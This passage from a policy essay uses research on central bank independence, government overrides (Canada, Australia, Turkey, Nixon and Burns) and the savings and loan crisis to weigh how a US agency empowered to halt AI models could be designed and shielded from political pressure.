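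Other economists disputed that society must accept a poorer response to shocks in exchange for lower inflation. McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that average inflation and the response to shocks are separate matters, so a bank can avoid the bias and still be flexible. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes giving the banker society's weights but a lower inflation target. In the example, a target of −2 and a bias of 2 would bring average inflation to zero, and the banker would respond to shocks just as society would. Herrendorf and Lockwood found in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* that a conservative banker can still be useful if wage setters learn something about a shock before they sign contracts, because the bias then varies and the government may not be able to write a target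 for every circumstance.

### Inflation under independent central banks

Early evidence seemed to strongly favor independence. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared average inflation from 1955 to 1988 in 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They reported a "near perfect negative correlation" between independence and inflation. They also found little sign that independence affected the level or variability of growth or unemployment. This last result doesn't fit well with Rogoff's account, in which conservative central bankers let output vary more. Perhaps the shocks were small, or the independent banks put less weight on inflation than his banker does.

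A study of 16 similar countries can't show whether the law itself lowered inflation, so the next step was to study more countries and code their laws in detail. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covered up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It opens with a children's story in which Frog and Toad try to stop eating cookies. Frog puts the cookies in a box, ties it with string and sets it on a high shelf, and at each step Toad points out that they can undo it.

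Their legal index has 16 components, each scored from 0 to 1. One covers dismissal, the issue in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Cook*. A law scores 1 on this component if it has no provision for removing the governor, 0.83 if it allows removal only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if the executive can remove the governor unconditionally. Other components cover who settles conflicts with the government, whether price stability is the bank's main goal, and how much the bank may lend to the state.

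In industrial countries, a higher score for the central bank's legal independence was associated with lower inflation. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top corresponded to roughly 6 points less inflation a year, but the typical difference between rich countries, about 0.16 on the scale, corresponded to only about one point. The limits on lending to the government accounted for the result. The rules on the governor's appointment and dismissal, on who makes policy and on the bank's goals added nothing significant. This is a reason for caution about designing an AI agency around tenure protection alone, although many of these legal features occur together and are hard to separate statistically.

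In developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but the turnover of governors did. Countries that replaced the governor more often had higher inflation, and the effect was clearest where governors lasted less than four years on average, about the length of an electoral cycle. Causation ran both ways, with high inflation in one decade predicting more turnover in the next, and high turnover predicting more inflation. An agency that fails visibly may therefore lose its protection just when it needs it, regardless of its statute.

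Scores for central bank independence are open to dispute. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) cites a comparison of two leading indices across 17 countries, which found that nearly a third of the scores on their shared criteria depended on debatable readings of the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that some samples mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, even though central banks behave quite differently under the two.

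### Who supports the central bank?

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, offered a different explanation for the correlation. Lowering inflation hurts some people, so a law alone does not keep a central bank independent, and some group has to defend it. Posen argued that banks and other financial firms did this, and that central banks were most independent where the financial sector was most united against inflation and best placed to lobby.

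Posen built an index of this opposition from four features of each country: whether banks may also deal in securities or insurance, whether someone other than the central bank supervises them, whether the state is federal, and how fragmented the parties in the legislature are. In 17 OECD countries between 1950 and 1989, a higher index predicted greater independence and lower inflation. Annual inflation was 1.3 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. Once he controlled for the index, legal independence had no significant effect on inflation. He got a similar result for 32 countries, including developing ones with low or moderate inflation.

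Posen designed the index himself, and federalism or party structure could affect inflation in other ways. He still saw a use for independence. In his account, the financial sector can't run monetary policy itself, so low inflation takes both an institution to do it and the sector's support.

He also pointed to evidence on whether people believe independent banks. If wage setters trust an announcement that inflation will fall from 2 to 0, they agree to lower wage increases and output does not fall. If they distrust it and the bank goes ahead anyway, output falls by 2 points in the model above. Countries with independent banks should therefore lose less output when they bring inflation down. Three studies from 1994 and 1995, one of them Posen's own, found that unemployment rose at least as much in those countries when inflation was brought down, and apparently more. One possible reason is that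 people who have lived with stable prices sign longer contracts, which adjust slowly. Even so, the finding counts against the view that independence works by making promises believable.

Campillo and Miron tested central bank independence against a wider set of rival explanations, using average inflation in 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. On its own, independence was associated with lower inflation in the 18 high-income countries but not elsewhere. When they added political instability, openness to trade, income, past inflation, government debt and other controls, the effect in the high-income countries halved and was no longer statistically significant. That regression estimates ten coefficients from 18 countries, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

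Their result on trade is more interesting for the theory. Countries that imported more had lower inflation, and one explanation is that surprise inflation weakens the currency and so benefits an open economy less. In the model, such a country gains less by breaking its promise of low inflation, whoever runs the central bank. Time inconsistency may therefore be a real problem even if central bank independence does little to solve it.

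### Reforms under weak and strong constraints

Comparisons between countries cannot rule out that low-inflation countries differ in some way that nobody measured. Acemoglu and colleagues instead followed 52 countries from 1972 to 2005 and tested whether inflation fell within each country after a major legal reform. On average, the fall was small and not statistically significant.

They expected the effect to depend on how far courts, legislatures and elections already limited the country's leaders. Where limits are strong, policy is already decent and reform has little to fix. In Britain, for example, inflation was low before the Bank of England became independent. Where limits are weak, leaders ignore the reform. Zimbabwe, for example, gave its central bank more independence in 1995 and later had runaway inflation. Reform should therefore help most where limits are moderate.

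The data broadly fitted this. Among the 40 countries that changed their laws, reform in the middle group was associated with a fall of 24 points in annual inflation, calculated at the sample's average rate of 58%. At the median rate of 8%, the same estimate gives a fall of 11 points, which is more than the inflation rate itself, so the estimate must come mainly from countries with very high inflation. The researchers found no effect in countries with strong limits and usually none in countries with weak limits, but in several tests the difference between the weak and middle groups was not statistically significant.

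Acemoglu and colleagues describe their results as conditional correlations and warn against reading them as causal. Governments often made central banks independent as part of a wider package of measures against inflation, and in Bolivia and Chile inflation was falling before the reform. They also doubt that time inconsistency explains very high inflation, which they attribute mostly to governments printing money to pay for patronage. So the clearest gains from independence appear in countries where, by their account, time inconsistency was not the main problem.

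The finding of no effect under strong limits is less discouraging for the United States than it looks, because those countries had little inflation to remove. By contrast, no country has a record of well-judged interventions at AI developers that would make an agency unnecessary.

Another finding by Acemoglu and colleagues is more troubling for AI. When politicians lose one tool, they may reach for another, which the researchers call the seesaw effect. After Colombia and Argentina made their central banks independent in the early 1990s, inflation fell but government spending rose. The statistical evidence for this effect across countries is weaker than for the fall in inflation, but the logic applies easily to Washington. If Congress gave an agency the sole power to stop a model on safety grounds, a president who wanted to favor or punish a developer could still use defense contracts, export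 controls on chips and the prospect of a government stake in the company.

### The recent, larger studies

Newer work, which uses a legal index covering 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, is more favorable to independence. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) found that greater independence lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. Unlike most earlier researchers, they found larger long-run effects in developing countries. If the effect takes years to build, studies that looked for a prompt drop after each reform would have understated it.

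Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025) studied how independence might work, using the same number of countries and years. They found that reforms made monetary policy more disciplined and more credible, especially in democracies. According to the European Central Bank (ECB) working paper on this research (2025), larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect on discipline, and reforms had a larger effect in countries that had not reversed earlier ones. Jung works at the ECB, which has an interest in the answer, though Romelli's index is based on published laws that others can check.

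These studies address some of the old objections. Critics suspect that globalisation or the calm decades before 2007 produced low inflation, and researchers responded by comparing each country before and after its reform, as the Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reported. But governments choose when to reform. A public tired of inflation may demand both a new central bank law and lower inflation, and inflation would then fall even if the law did nothing. A recent study of 37 advanced economies found no significant effect of independence and linked central bank performance to the general quality of a country's institutions, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025).

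The correlation shows that a rich democracy can hand a powerful economic decision to unelected officials for decades without visible harm to growth, and usually with low inflation, but not that the legal form makes people believe a promise of low inflation. The law probably helps if its goal already has political support and politicians leave the law alone for about ten years. Congress would be creating an AI agency without knowing whether either condition will hold.

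### Setting interest rates and stepping in at a developer

Central banks also get regular chances to correct their mistakes and a public measure of their results, which no statute can give an AI agency. They set interest rates several times a year, and can cut them again if they raise them too far. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone can compare it with the target. Bad judgment therefore becomes apparent within a few years even at a bank with a good law, and a bank with a weak law can earn trust by hitting its target.

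An AI agency might order a halt to a training run once in ten years. Some interventions are easy to undo, as the controls on Fable 5 were after 18 days. Halting a training run for months or putting a company into receivership is harder to undo, because engineers leave, customers sign with rivals and competitors catch up. Nobody publishes a measure of the danger that the agency averted. If it stops a model and no disaster follows, its supporters will credit the order, the developer will call it needless, and the facts will fit both accounts.

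Evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe would build up slowly. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% on the first view and 99% on the second. An observer who initially thought the two views equally likely would, after ten such years, favor the lower figure by only 52 to 48. The same observer could learn a great deal about a central bank from ten years of monthly inflation figures.

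An agency could create more evidence by making smaller decisions often. It could inspect models, publish its estimates of lesser incidents such as security breaches, and let outsiders score the estimates. This would show whether its staff are competent and even-handed, but not whether they are right about catastrophes, which may come from capabilities that no earlier model had.

Another difference is that a central bank deals with millions of workers and firms that set wages and prices, none of which can bargain with it over its next move. An AI agency would face a handful of developers with lobbyists and better technical staff than its own. Posen's question about who would defend the agency also has no clear answer. Banks had a lasting commercial reason to want low inflation. Insurers, or developers worried about reckless rivals, might want a strict AI agency, but so far neither group has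 become a dependable ally.

### An agency more worried than the public

The natural counterpart of Rogoff's banker is an agency that fears catastrophe more than the public does. Whether the extra fear would help depends on whether an agency that shared the public's values would already step in. In the earlier worked example it would, because stepping in at a racing developer cost 10 and averted harm that society counted as 15, so the extra fear adds nothing.

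Suppose instead that society counts the harm as only 8. An agency that shared this view would not step in. The developer would know this and not be careful, and society would suffer the harm. An agency that counted the harm as 12 would step in. The developer would expect this and be careful, so society would suffer neither the harm nor the cost of intervention. The public is better off with an agency that worries more about the harm than it does, just as it is better off with Rogoff's banker, who worries more about inflation.

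The error appears once the danger is uncertain. In the earlier example, the harm is 15 and the cost of stepping in is 10. If the harm will happen with probability *q*, society would want the agency to step in only if 15*q* exceeds 10, that is, if *q* is above two thirds. An agency that counts the harm as 30 would step in whenever *q* is above one third. At a probability of 40%, it would accept a cost of 10 to avert an expected harm that society values at 6.

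Some of the models the authority stops in this way will belong to careful developers. If it stops too many of these models, caution no longer protects a developer from being stopped, and developers again have an incentive to race, as in the earlier example.

Such an agency would also respond badly to surprises, as Rogoff's central banker does. If a wave of cyberattacks made a restricted model urgently useful to defenders, an agency with a narrow safety mandate would be slow to release it. OpenAI made a similar objection to customer-by-customer approval in June. Rogoff's ideal weight on inflation was finite, and likewise too much weight on safety would make the agency a worse regulator.

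The comparison with central banks fails because the two disagreements are about different things. Rogoff's banker and the public agree on how the economy works and differ only in how much they dislike inflation. In AI, people who fear catastrophe more than the public does mostly think it is more likely. They may be right, especially if they have seen secret test results. In that case, an agency staffed by them is better informed than the public and should act on what it knows. If they are wrong, the agency will keep stopping safe models, and its staff will see years without a catastrophe as a sign of success.

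## When governments overrule their central banks

An agency that keeps stopping safe models needs someone who can overrule it, but whoever can do that can also overrule it when it is right. Governments have faced this problem with their central banks for decades. In some countries the law lets ministers instruct the bank. Elsewhere a president has dismissed the governor or pressured him in private. The most important feature of each route is how much it harms the politician who takes it.

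### Canada's written directive

Canada wrote its override into law after a fight that its politicians had no procedure for settling. When Parliament created the Bank of Canada in 1934, early finance ministers accepted that the government was ultimately responsible for monetary policy and that a governor who disagreed with it had to resign. By the late 1950s, ministers no longer accepted this. The governor, James Coyne, had raised interest rates to fight inflation. *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence* (Chant 2022) recounts that when the opposition blamed the government, the government disowned the policy. Coyne made things worse by giving eight speeches, several of which attacked the government's economic record.

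The Conservative government made accusations against Coyne over an increase in his pension, which the Bank's directors had approved without him, and in 1961 it introduced a bill to declare his office vacant. The bill passed easily in the House of Commons, where the Conservatives had a huge majority. The Liberal majority in the Senate sent it to a committee that let Coyne speak. The committee advised dropping the bill and found that he "did not misconduct himself in office", according to *Statement by J. E. Coyne* (Coyne, 1961), issued the same day. The full Senate agreed, and Coyne then resigned.

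Siklos (2008), in *Revisiting the Coyne Affair*, reconstructed the economic data officials had at the time. He judged that the Bank had kept policy too tight for about two quarters and then quickly loosened it, and he called the case against Coyne "not proven".

Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, would take the job only if the government clarified who had the final say. His proposal became law in 1967 and is now section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985). The finance minister and the governor must consult regularly. If they still disagree, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, send the governor a written directive "in specific terms and applicable for a specified period", and the Bank must comply. The government must immediately publish the directive in its official journal and present it to Parliament within 15 days or, if Parliament isn't sitting, soon after it next sits.

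No minister has ever issued a directive, though Chant cites former governor John Crow's suggestion that a government had considered it at least once. Past governors have signaled that they would resign if given one, according to MNI's *BOC Needs Better Legal Protection Of Its Autonomy*. A minister who used the power would therefore have to defend a published order in Parliament while looking for a new governor.

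*Don't Take It for Granted* (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025) argues that a determined government could still abuse section 14. If Parliament deleted the section, ministers could fall back on dismissing the governor, but a Canadian governor serves during "good behaviour" and could contest the dismissal in court, leaving monetary policy uncertain for a long time. Parliament could instead allow a directive only after the Bank had missed its inflation target for a sustained period, but the target is not in the Act. The paper prefers requiring the minister to put the directive to the House of Commons as a motion before issuing it. Opposition parties could then attack it, and markets could react, while the government still had time to back down.

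They hoped for a debate on this before the renewal of the Bank's five-year mandate in 2026. The government and the Bank renewed the 2% inflation target on 5 November, and *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (Lord, 2026), a news agency report, mentions no change to the directive. The renewal is itself a form of control, and a government that can openly revise the Bank's goal every five years has less reason to interfere with the decisions in between.

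### Australia's attempt to give up its veto

Under section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act 1959, if the treasurer and the Bank cannot agree on policy, the Governor-General can settle it by an order, which in practice means that the cabinet decides. The government must then tell the Bank that it accepts responsibility for the policy, and give Parliament the order, a statement of its own and a statement from the Bank. No Australian government has used the power, according to a Senate committee report.

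In 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended removing the government's power to override the bank. The reviewers noted that inflation had been higher and economies had done worse where governments intervened in monetary policy. They also told senators that the central bank laws of comparable countries contained no such power, but Canada's does. Many people wanted to keep the override as a check on unelected board members.

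The Labor government sided with the reviewers and introduced the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Bill 2023* to repeal the override. Parliament passed the bill a year later but kept the override as an emergency power. The government had already offered this concession in talks with the opposition, according to InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024). During the same negotiations, the Greens, whose votes could also have helped pass the bill, called on the government to use the power immediately to force the Reserve Bank to cut interest rates, but Labor refused.

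Australia's experience shows the attraction and the danger of an unused override. Legislators who said they supported the Bank's independence still wanted a way to stop it in an emergency. But the Greens, who simply wanted lower interest rates, could point to a legal power that would deliver them. They faced no consequences for asking the treasurer to use it, although he would have if he had agreed.

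### Why a costly override can be better than none

The economist Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) made the theoretical case for letting governments keep the power to overrule their central banks. It started from Rogoff's conservative central banker, who responds weakly to large shocks. In Lohmann's model, society first chooses the banker and a fixed cost, *c*, that the government incurs if it overrules him. Workers and firms then agree on wages, a shock hits, and the banker sets inflation. The government either accepts his choice or incurs *c* and sets inflation itself.

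The earlier inflation example shows what this changes, with λ at 0.5 for society and the government and 0.1 for the banker, *k* at 4 and expected inflation at 0.4. The government's gain from overruling the banker is ½(1 + λ) times the square of the gap between the inflation it wants and the inflation he chooses. With the government's λ of 0.5, that is 0.75 × gap².

| Shock to output | Inflation the banker would choose | Inflation the government would choose | Government's gain from overruling |
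| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| −3 points | 0.67 | 2.47 | 2.4 |
| −6 points | 0.95 | 3.47 | 4.8 |

Let *c* be 3. The government leaves the banker alone in a calm year and after the smaller shock, because it would lose more by overruling him than it would gain. After the larger shock it would overrule him. He foresees this and raises inflation from 0.95 to 1.47, which cuts the government's gain from overruling him to exactly 3 and leaves it no reason to act. Society's loss falls from 22.8 to 21.0. But people will expect slightly higher inflation on average, because they know the banker sometimes gives way, and these figures ignore that small rise.

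If *c* were below 0.85, the banker would have to give way even in a calm year, and society would lose part of the benefit of appointing him. If *c* were infinite, he would never give way, however bad the shock. Lohmann proved that the best value of *c* is positive and finite, so a government does better with an override that carries some penalty than with a penalty-free override or none at all.

In her model the government never overrules the banker, because he always changes policy in time to avoid it. Decades without a directive in Canada and Australia could therefore mean either that ministers left the central bank alone or that governors sensed trouble and adjusted. Legal measures of independence don't settle the question either. One index that Chant reproduces ranks Australia's central bank last of 11, at 0.25 against Canada's 0.48 and the United States' 0.40, although Australian ministers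 have never used their veto.

Lohmann also took it for granted that someone would make the government pay *c*. In Turkey nobody could.

### Three governors in Turkey

Since 2001, Turkish law had left interest rates to the central bank. But after the country moved to an executive presidency in 2018, the president could replace the bank's governor by decree, without a vote in parliament. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, the reverse of what most economists think. Between July 2019 and March 2021 he removed three governors.

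| Governor removed | Policy rate at removal | Latest annual inflation | What the successor did | Inflation afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murat Çetinkaya, 6 July 2019 | 24% | 15.7% | Cut to 8.25% by May 2020 | 11.9% in October 2020 |
| Murat Uysal, 7 November 2020 | 10.25% | 11.9% | Raised to 19% by March 2021 | 16.2% in March 2021 |
| Naci Ağbal, 20 March 2021 | 19% | 15.6% | Cut to 14% by December 2021 | 36.1% in December 2021 |

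Erdoğan said openly that Çetinkaya had not followed instructions to cut rates. Inflation dropped below 9% in the autumn of 2019, which made the dismissal look harmless for a while, but much of the fall came from the 2018 currency crisis's price jump passing out of the annual figure. Erdoğan dismissed Uysal after the lira had sunk to record lows, and the replacement, Ağbal, raised rates sharply, so a dismissal can bring in someone tougher. But Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal after only four and a half months, two days after Ağbal's last increase, from 17% to 19%.

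Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, had criticized high interest rates in a newspaper column. After six months, he cut rates while inflation was rising. Annual inflation peaked at 85.5% in October 2022. Energy prices and the war in Ukraine raised inflation elsewhere too that year, but the euro area's rate peaked at 10.6%, so most of the difference had domestic causes. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan let the bank raise its rate from 8.5% to 50% in less than a year.

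We cannot isolate the effect of dismissal from three cases in one country, but the order of events gives some evidence about incentives. A governor who had watched two predecessors lose their jobs over interest rates did not need to be told what the president wanted. In Lohmann's terms, *c* was close to zero, so the banker had to give way even in calm years. President Trump also tried to dismiss the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook.

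### Nixon and Arthur Burns

President Richard Nixon blamed tight money for his narrow defeat in the 1960 election. In 1970, without dismissing anyone, he appointed a friend and former adviser, Arthur Burns, to chair the Federal Reserve. At the swearing-in he joked that he respected Burns's independence and hoped that Burns would independently conclude that the president was right.

As the 1972 election approached, Nixon constantly pressed Arthur Burns, the Fed chairman. The evidence comes from Nixon's secret tapes of his conversations and from Burns's diary, which became public only in 2008. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) quotes from both. In March 1971 Burns wrote that he was convinced the president would "do anything to be reelected". That autumn he recorded receiving a stern letter from Nixon urging him to expand the money supply, and by November he was assuring Nixon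 that he was looking after it.

Burns never says in his diary that he changed policy to please the president, and at least one historian thinks he sincerely blamed inflation on causes such as union power. So Drechsel also looked at the votes of the committee that sets interest rates. Between Burns's appointment and the 1972 election, members cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy than the committee adopted. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, they cast 17, 12 of them for easier policy. Burns seems to have pulled his colleagues toward lower rates before the election and higher rates after it.

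To estimate how political pressure affects prices, Drechsel went through presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and counted more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. A president may also call the chair for advice in a recession, so the count alone doesn't measure pressure. Drechsel therefore put the quarterly count into a statistical model with interest rates, prices, output and government finances. He defined a "political pressure shock" as a disturbance that raises the number of contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices. He also required that these shocks explain most of the jump in contacts in the second half of 1971, when Nixon and Burns spoke 17 times in each quarter.

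In the model, a shock that adds 10 contacts in a quarter lowers interest rates by about one percentage point and leaves prices about 4% higher after several years. Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, sustained for six months, would be 17 contacts. Multiplying 4% by 1.7 gives 6.8%, the basis for Drechsel's headline estimate of a price level about 7% higher after a decade. He found no gain in output or employment.

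The 7% figure is rough. It treats all 17 contacts as pressure, and a 2024 version of the paper put the effect at more than 8%. Drechsel's method assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only their later path is a finding. That path also depends heavily on his reading of 1971. When he dropped his assumption about that year, the estimated effect on prices faded to around zero after three quarters, with wide uncertainty. Other events in 1971, including the end of the dollar's link to gold, may also have affected prices. To try to account for them, he estimated a general inflationary shock for 1971 without the contact data, and its effect on prices was short-lived. When he added evidence of Lyndon Johnson's pressure in the 1960s, the result was similar to his main estimate.

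Drechsel also found that pressure raised inflation more than an ordinary interest rate cut did, which he explains by people noticing the pressure. If a president influenced the bank in complete secrecy, wage setters would react as they would to any rate cut, but if they learn of the pressure, they expect more of it. Inflation expectations did rise more after pressure than after an ordinary cut, though with a long delay. When the model included newspaper coverage of presidential pressure, it showed a larger and clearer rise in prices.

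Counting private contacts misses pressure that a president applies in the open. In the Fed chairs' calendars, which are less detailed, Drechsel found only nine meetings between Trump and the chair during Trump's first term. In his second term, Trump has repeatedly attacked the chair, Jerome Powell, for not cutting rates faster, and in January 2026 the Justice Department investigated Powell and threatened criminal charges. Powell called the threats "pretexts" (Bickis, 2026, *Loss of independence of U.S. Fed would particularly affect Canada*).

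### Who makes the government pay

Lohmann's result depends on a penalty for overruling the central bank that the government cannot waive when it becomes inconvenient. McCallum's objection, that delegation relocates the commitment problem without solving it, is strongest here. Economists had proposed contracts that would cut a governor's pay for every point of inflation, and McCallum asked why the government would enforce them. If it wanted the inflation, because of an election or a weak economy, it could let the governor keep his pay. Turkey is a clear example of the same problem. The law gave the central bank control of interest rates, but the president, who was supposed to respect that law, had the strongest motive not to.

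Canada's experience in 1961 suggests that a check on a government works better when the government doesn't control it. Diefenbaker's government wanted to remove its central bank governor as much as Erdoğan did, and it had a large majority in the House of Commons. But it also needed the Senate, which its opponents controlled. Ministers who issue a directive today also face consequences from people they don't control, such as opposition members, journalists, bond traders and a governor who can resign.

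Philip Keefer and David Stasavage turned this into a general argument in *The Limits of Delegation* (2003). They use the term "veto player" for an actor whose consent is needed to change policy. If one party controls every veto point, it can take back the bank's powers as easily as it gave them, and wage setters will treat the bank's promises as the government's own. If several veto players must agree, and at least one prefers the bank's policy to what the government would do, the bank keeps its powers. Their disagreement is enough to protect the bank, even if none of them is virtuous or cares about keeping promises.

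Keefer and Stasavage tested this by comparing countries. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in countries with several veto players, but the association was weaker or absent in countries with only one. Governments with more veto players were also less likely to replace the central bank governor for political reasons. Both effects were stronger where the veto players were further apart politically. The finding on governors is more useful because it concerns how governments override a bank, not only the inflation that follows.

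The evidence is correlational, and countries with many veto players are often richer and have stronger courts. It also seems to conflict with the finding of Acemoglu and colleagues that central bank reform had no visible effect where limits on leaders were already strong. Both can be true, since delegation may need several veto players to last, and countries that have them may already have little inflation to reduce.

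Veto players can protect an agency only from changes that require their consent. In the United States, repealing an AI agency's statute would take both chambers of Congress and the president, or enough votes to override his veto. That would be difficult from January 2027, with Democrats running Congress and Trump in the White House. But if a president can dismiss the agency's head alone, he doesn't need to repeal the statute. In Canada, the Senate voted down the bill to remove Coyne, but he left anyway. Having many veto players also makes a bad agency hard to fix, and helps explain why Congress has not created an AI agency.

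### An override for an AI authority

Congress could base most of a workable override on the rules Canada and Australia have for overruling their central banks. The president would have to sign each order personally, so that an aide could not overrule the authority with a phone call. Each order would cover one decision about one developer's model, specify what the authority must do, and expire on a stated date. The president would have to consult the authority before signing, and the authority would put its view in writing. The government would then publish the order with its own statement and the authority's, and publicly accept responsibility for what followed.

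The statute would also have to make this the only valid way to instruct the authority on a case. Otherwise a president could avoid the political consequences of a public instruction by pressing the authority in private. The statute could require the authority to log every contact with elected officials, their staff and developers about a pending decision, and to publish the log after a fixed delay. Drechsel could study pressure on the Federal Reserve only because the White House had recorded whom the president met. If the log came out after 60 days instead of several decades, a president who applied private pressure would face political consequences while still in office.

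An expiry date on an override is less useful for AI than for interest rates. If a president cancels a halt for 30 days and the developer releases the model, the authority can order it withdrawn when the 30 days are over, but it cannot undo a cyberattack or recover copied model weights. A government order stopping a model the authority had cleared is easier to reverse, though it costs the developer sales. The statute could therefore let orders to stop a model take effect at once but delay orders to release one by several days, with immediate access only for named users who need it, such as teams defending hospital networks.

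A legislative debate before the order, as Kronick and colleagues propose for Canada, would fit American law poorly. Since the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, Congress cannot cancel an executive action by a vote that bypasses the president. It can, however, pass a statute under which an override lapses after 30 days unless Congress enacts an extension. To keep overruling the authority, a president would then need both chambers to vote for an extension, so the override would lapse if Congress were divided.

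Publication might also hurt an American president less than a Canadian finance minister. When ministers force a central bank to inflate, bondholders lose money and sell, and the government's borrowing costs rise within hours. But investors in an AI developer would make money when the president lifted a halt. The political damage would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from voters, from rival developers that had followed the rules, or from the resignation of the authority's head. Publication raises the damage above zero, but nobody knows whether it would reach the range needed in the worked example at the start.

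### Pressure on classified grounds

Outsiders could detect signs of Nixon's pressure partly because they had the same inflation and unemployment figures as Burns. Economists can use those figures to estimate the interest rate the Federal Reserve would normally have set. In the last quarter of 1971, the actual rate was more than one and a half percentage points lower than that estimate. The votes of individual committee members are also public, so outsiders can see that the dissenters wanted tighter policy.

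An AI authority would often base its decisions on evidence it could not publish, such as intelligence about a foreign government's use of a model, or test results that would show attackers how to use it. If the authority then cleared the model, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence justified the decision or the authority had given in to pressure.

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to object publicly. Coyne defended himself before a Senate committee and in the press. The head of an AI authority who did the same might have to reveal classified test results, which is a crime. In the United States the president has broad power over what stays classified, so he could release the parts of the file that support his decision and withhold the rest. Regular contact between the White House and the authority would also look normal, because the authority would depend on briefings from the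 intelligence agencies. That would make it harder to tell advice from pressure, which Drechsel had trouble doing even with the tapes.

Some of this is fixable. The authority could publish a rating for each model on a fixed scale before it decides anything. People could then see a sudden change in the rating, or a decision out of line with it, without seeing the underlying evidence. Dissenting officials could file their reasons with the congressional intelligence committees, whose members have access to secrets and belong to both parties. The president's reasons could become public automatically after a few years unless a court extended the secrecy. These measures would let a small group of people with clearances notice pressure, which is weaker protection than letting everyone notice it.

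Secret pressure on the authority would also mislead some developers but not others. In Drechsel's account, secret pressure on a central bank does not change expectations because the millions of people who set wages do not know about it. But there are only a handful of AI companies, and the one that benefits would often know about the pressure, since it probably asked for the favor. It would learn that the authority would not carry out its threat to stop it, and could race ahead while its more careful rivals still believed the threat and paid for precautions.

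## The FDIC and the rule that weak banks must be closed early

One defense against political pressure is to limit an agency's discretion, so that outsiders can see when it should have acted. Since 1991, American law has set numerical thresholds for when regulators must restrict a weak bank and when they must close it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees customers' deposits up to a limit, then takes over the bank and sells it or winds it up. Congress adopted the rule because regulators in the 1980s had the power to close insolvent savings institutions but left hundreds open.

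### Insolvent lenders that stayed open

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took in deposits and made long home loans at fixed interest rates. When rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* reports that 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent by the end of 1982. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. Econlib, an online economics reference, gives a later figure of $124 billion for taxpayers and about $30 billion more for healthy thrifts and banks.

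The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, practiced forbearance, choosing not to act against firms that met the condition for action. It did this partly by changing the condition. In 14 months it cut the capital a thrift had to hold, meaning the owners' stake in the business, from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. It also relaxed the accounting rules. For example, a healthy thrift that took over a failed one with mortgages worth $80,000 and deposits of $100,000 could record the $20,000 difference as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two thirds of the industry's official capital.

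Officials had reasons to wait. Many believed that the losses existed only on paper and that lower interest rates would reverse them. When rates fell in 1983, many thrifts did return to profit. The fund that insured thrift deposits also held only $6.3 billion, about a quarter of the estimated cost of the closures. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public by closing many thrifts at once.

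Waiting to close weak thrifts was expensive because it changed how owners behaved. For example, the owners of a thrift with assets of 95 and deposits of 100 have nothing left to lose. They might find a property deal that is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 20. If it gains, the assets are worth 105 and the owners have 5. If it loses, the owners still have nothing, and the insurer has to cover 25 instead of 5. The owners gain 2.5 on average from a deal that loses 5 on average, and the insurer's expected loss rises from 5 to 12.5. Owners whose capital is positive but below 10 would also take the deal, so a regulator who waits for insolvency acts too late to prevent it.

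Many thrifts gambled on property. Empire Savings, in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in 1984. Insolvent thrifts attracted deposits by offering high interest rates, so sound banks in Texas had to pay about half a percentage point more to keep their customers. The regulator's leniency toward reckless firms thus hurt careful ones, and an authority that let one AI developer race ahead would likewise hurt its careful rivals.

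### Five senators and Lincoln Savings

The best-known case of political pressure concerned Lincoln Savings, a California thrift whose owner, Charles Keating, gave generously to politicians. Examiners from San Francisco began looking into its rapid growth in March 1986. On 2 April 1987, four senators met Edwin Gray, the Bank Board's chairman. Gray later testified that Senator Dennis DeConcini proposed a deal in which Gray would drop a regulation curbing Lincoln's risky investments, as the Deseret News' *Ex-regulator calls meeting intimidating* (1990) reported. A week later, five senators met the examiners. One of the five, Alan Cranston, denied pressuring anyone at these meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), though he and DeConcini called Gray's successor in January 1989 to urge the sale of Lincoln to a buyer Keating had chosen.

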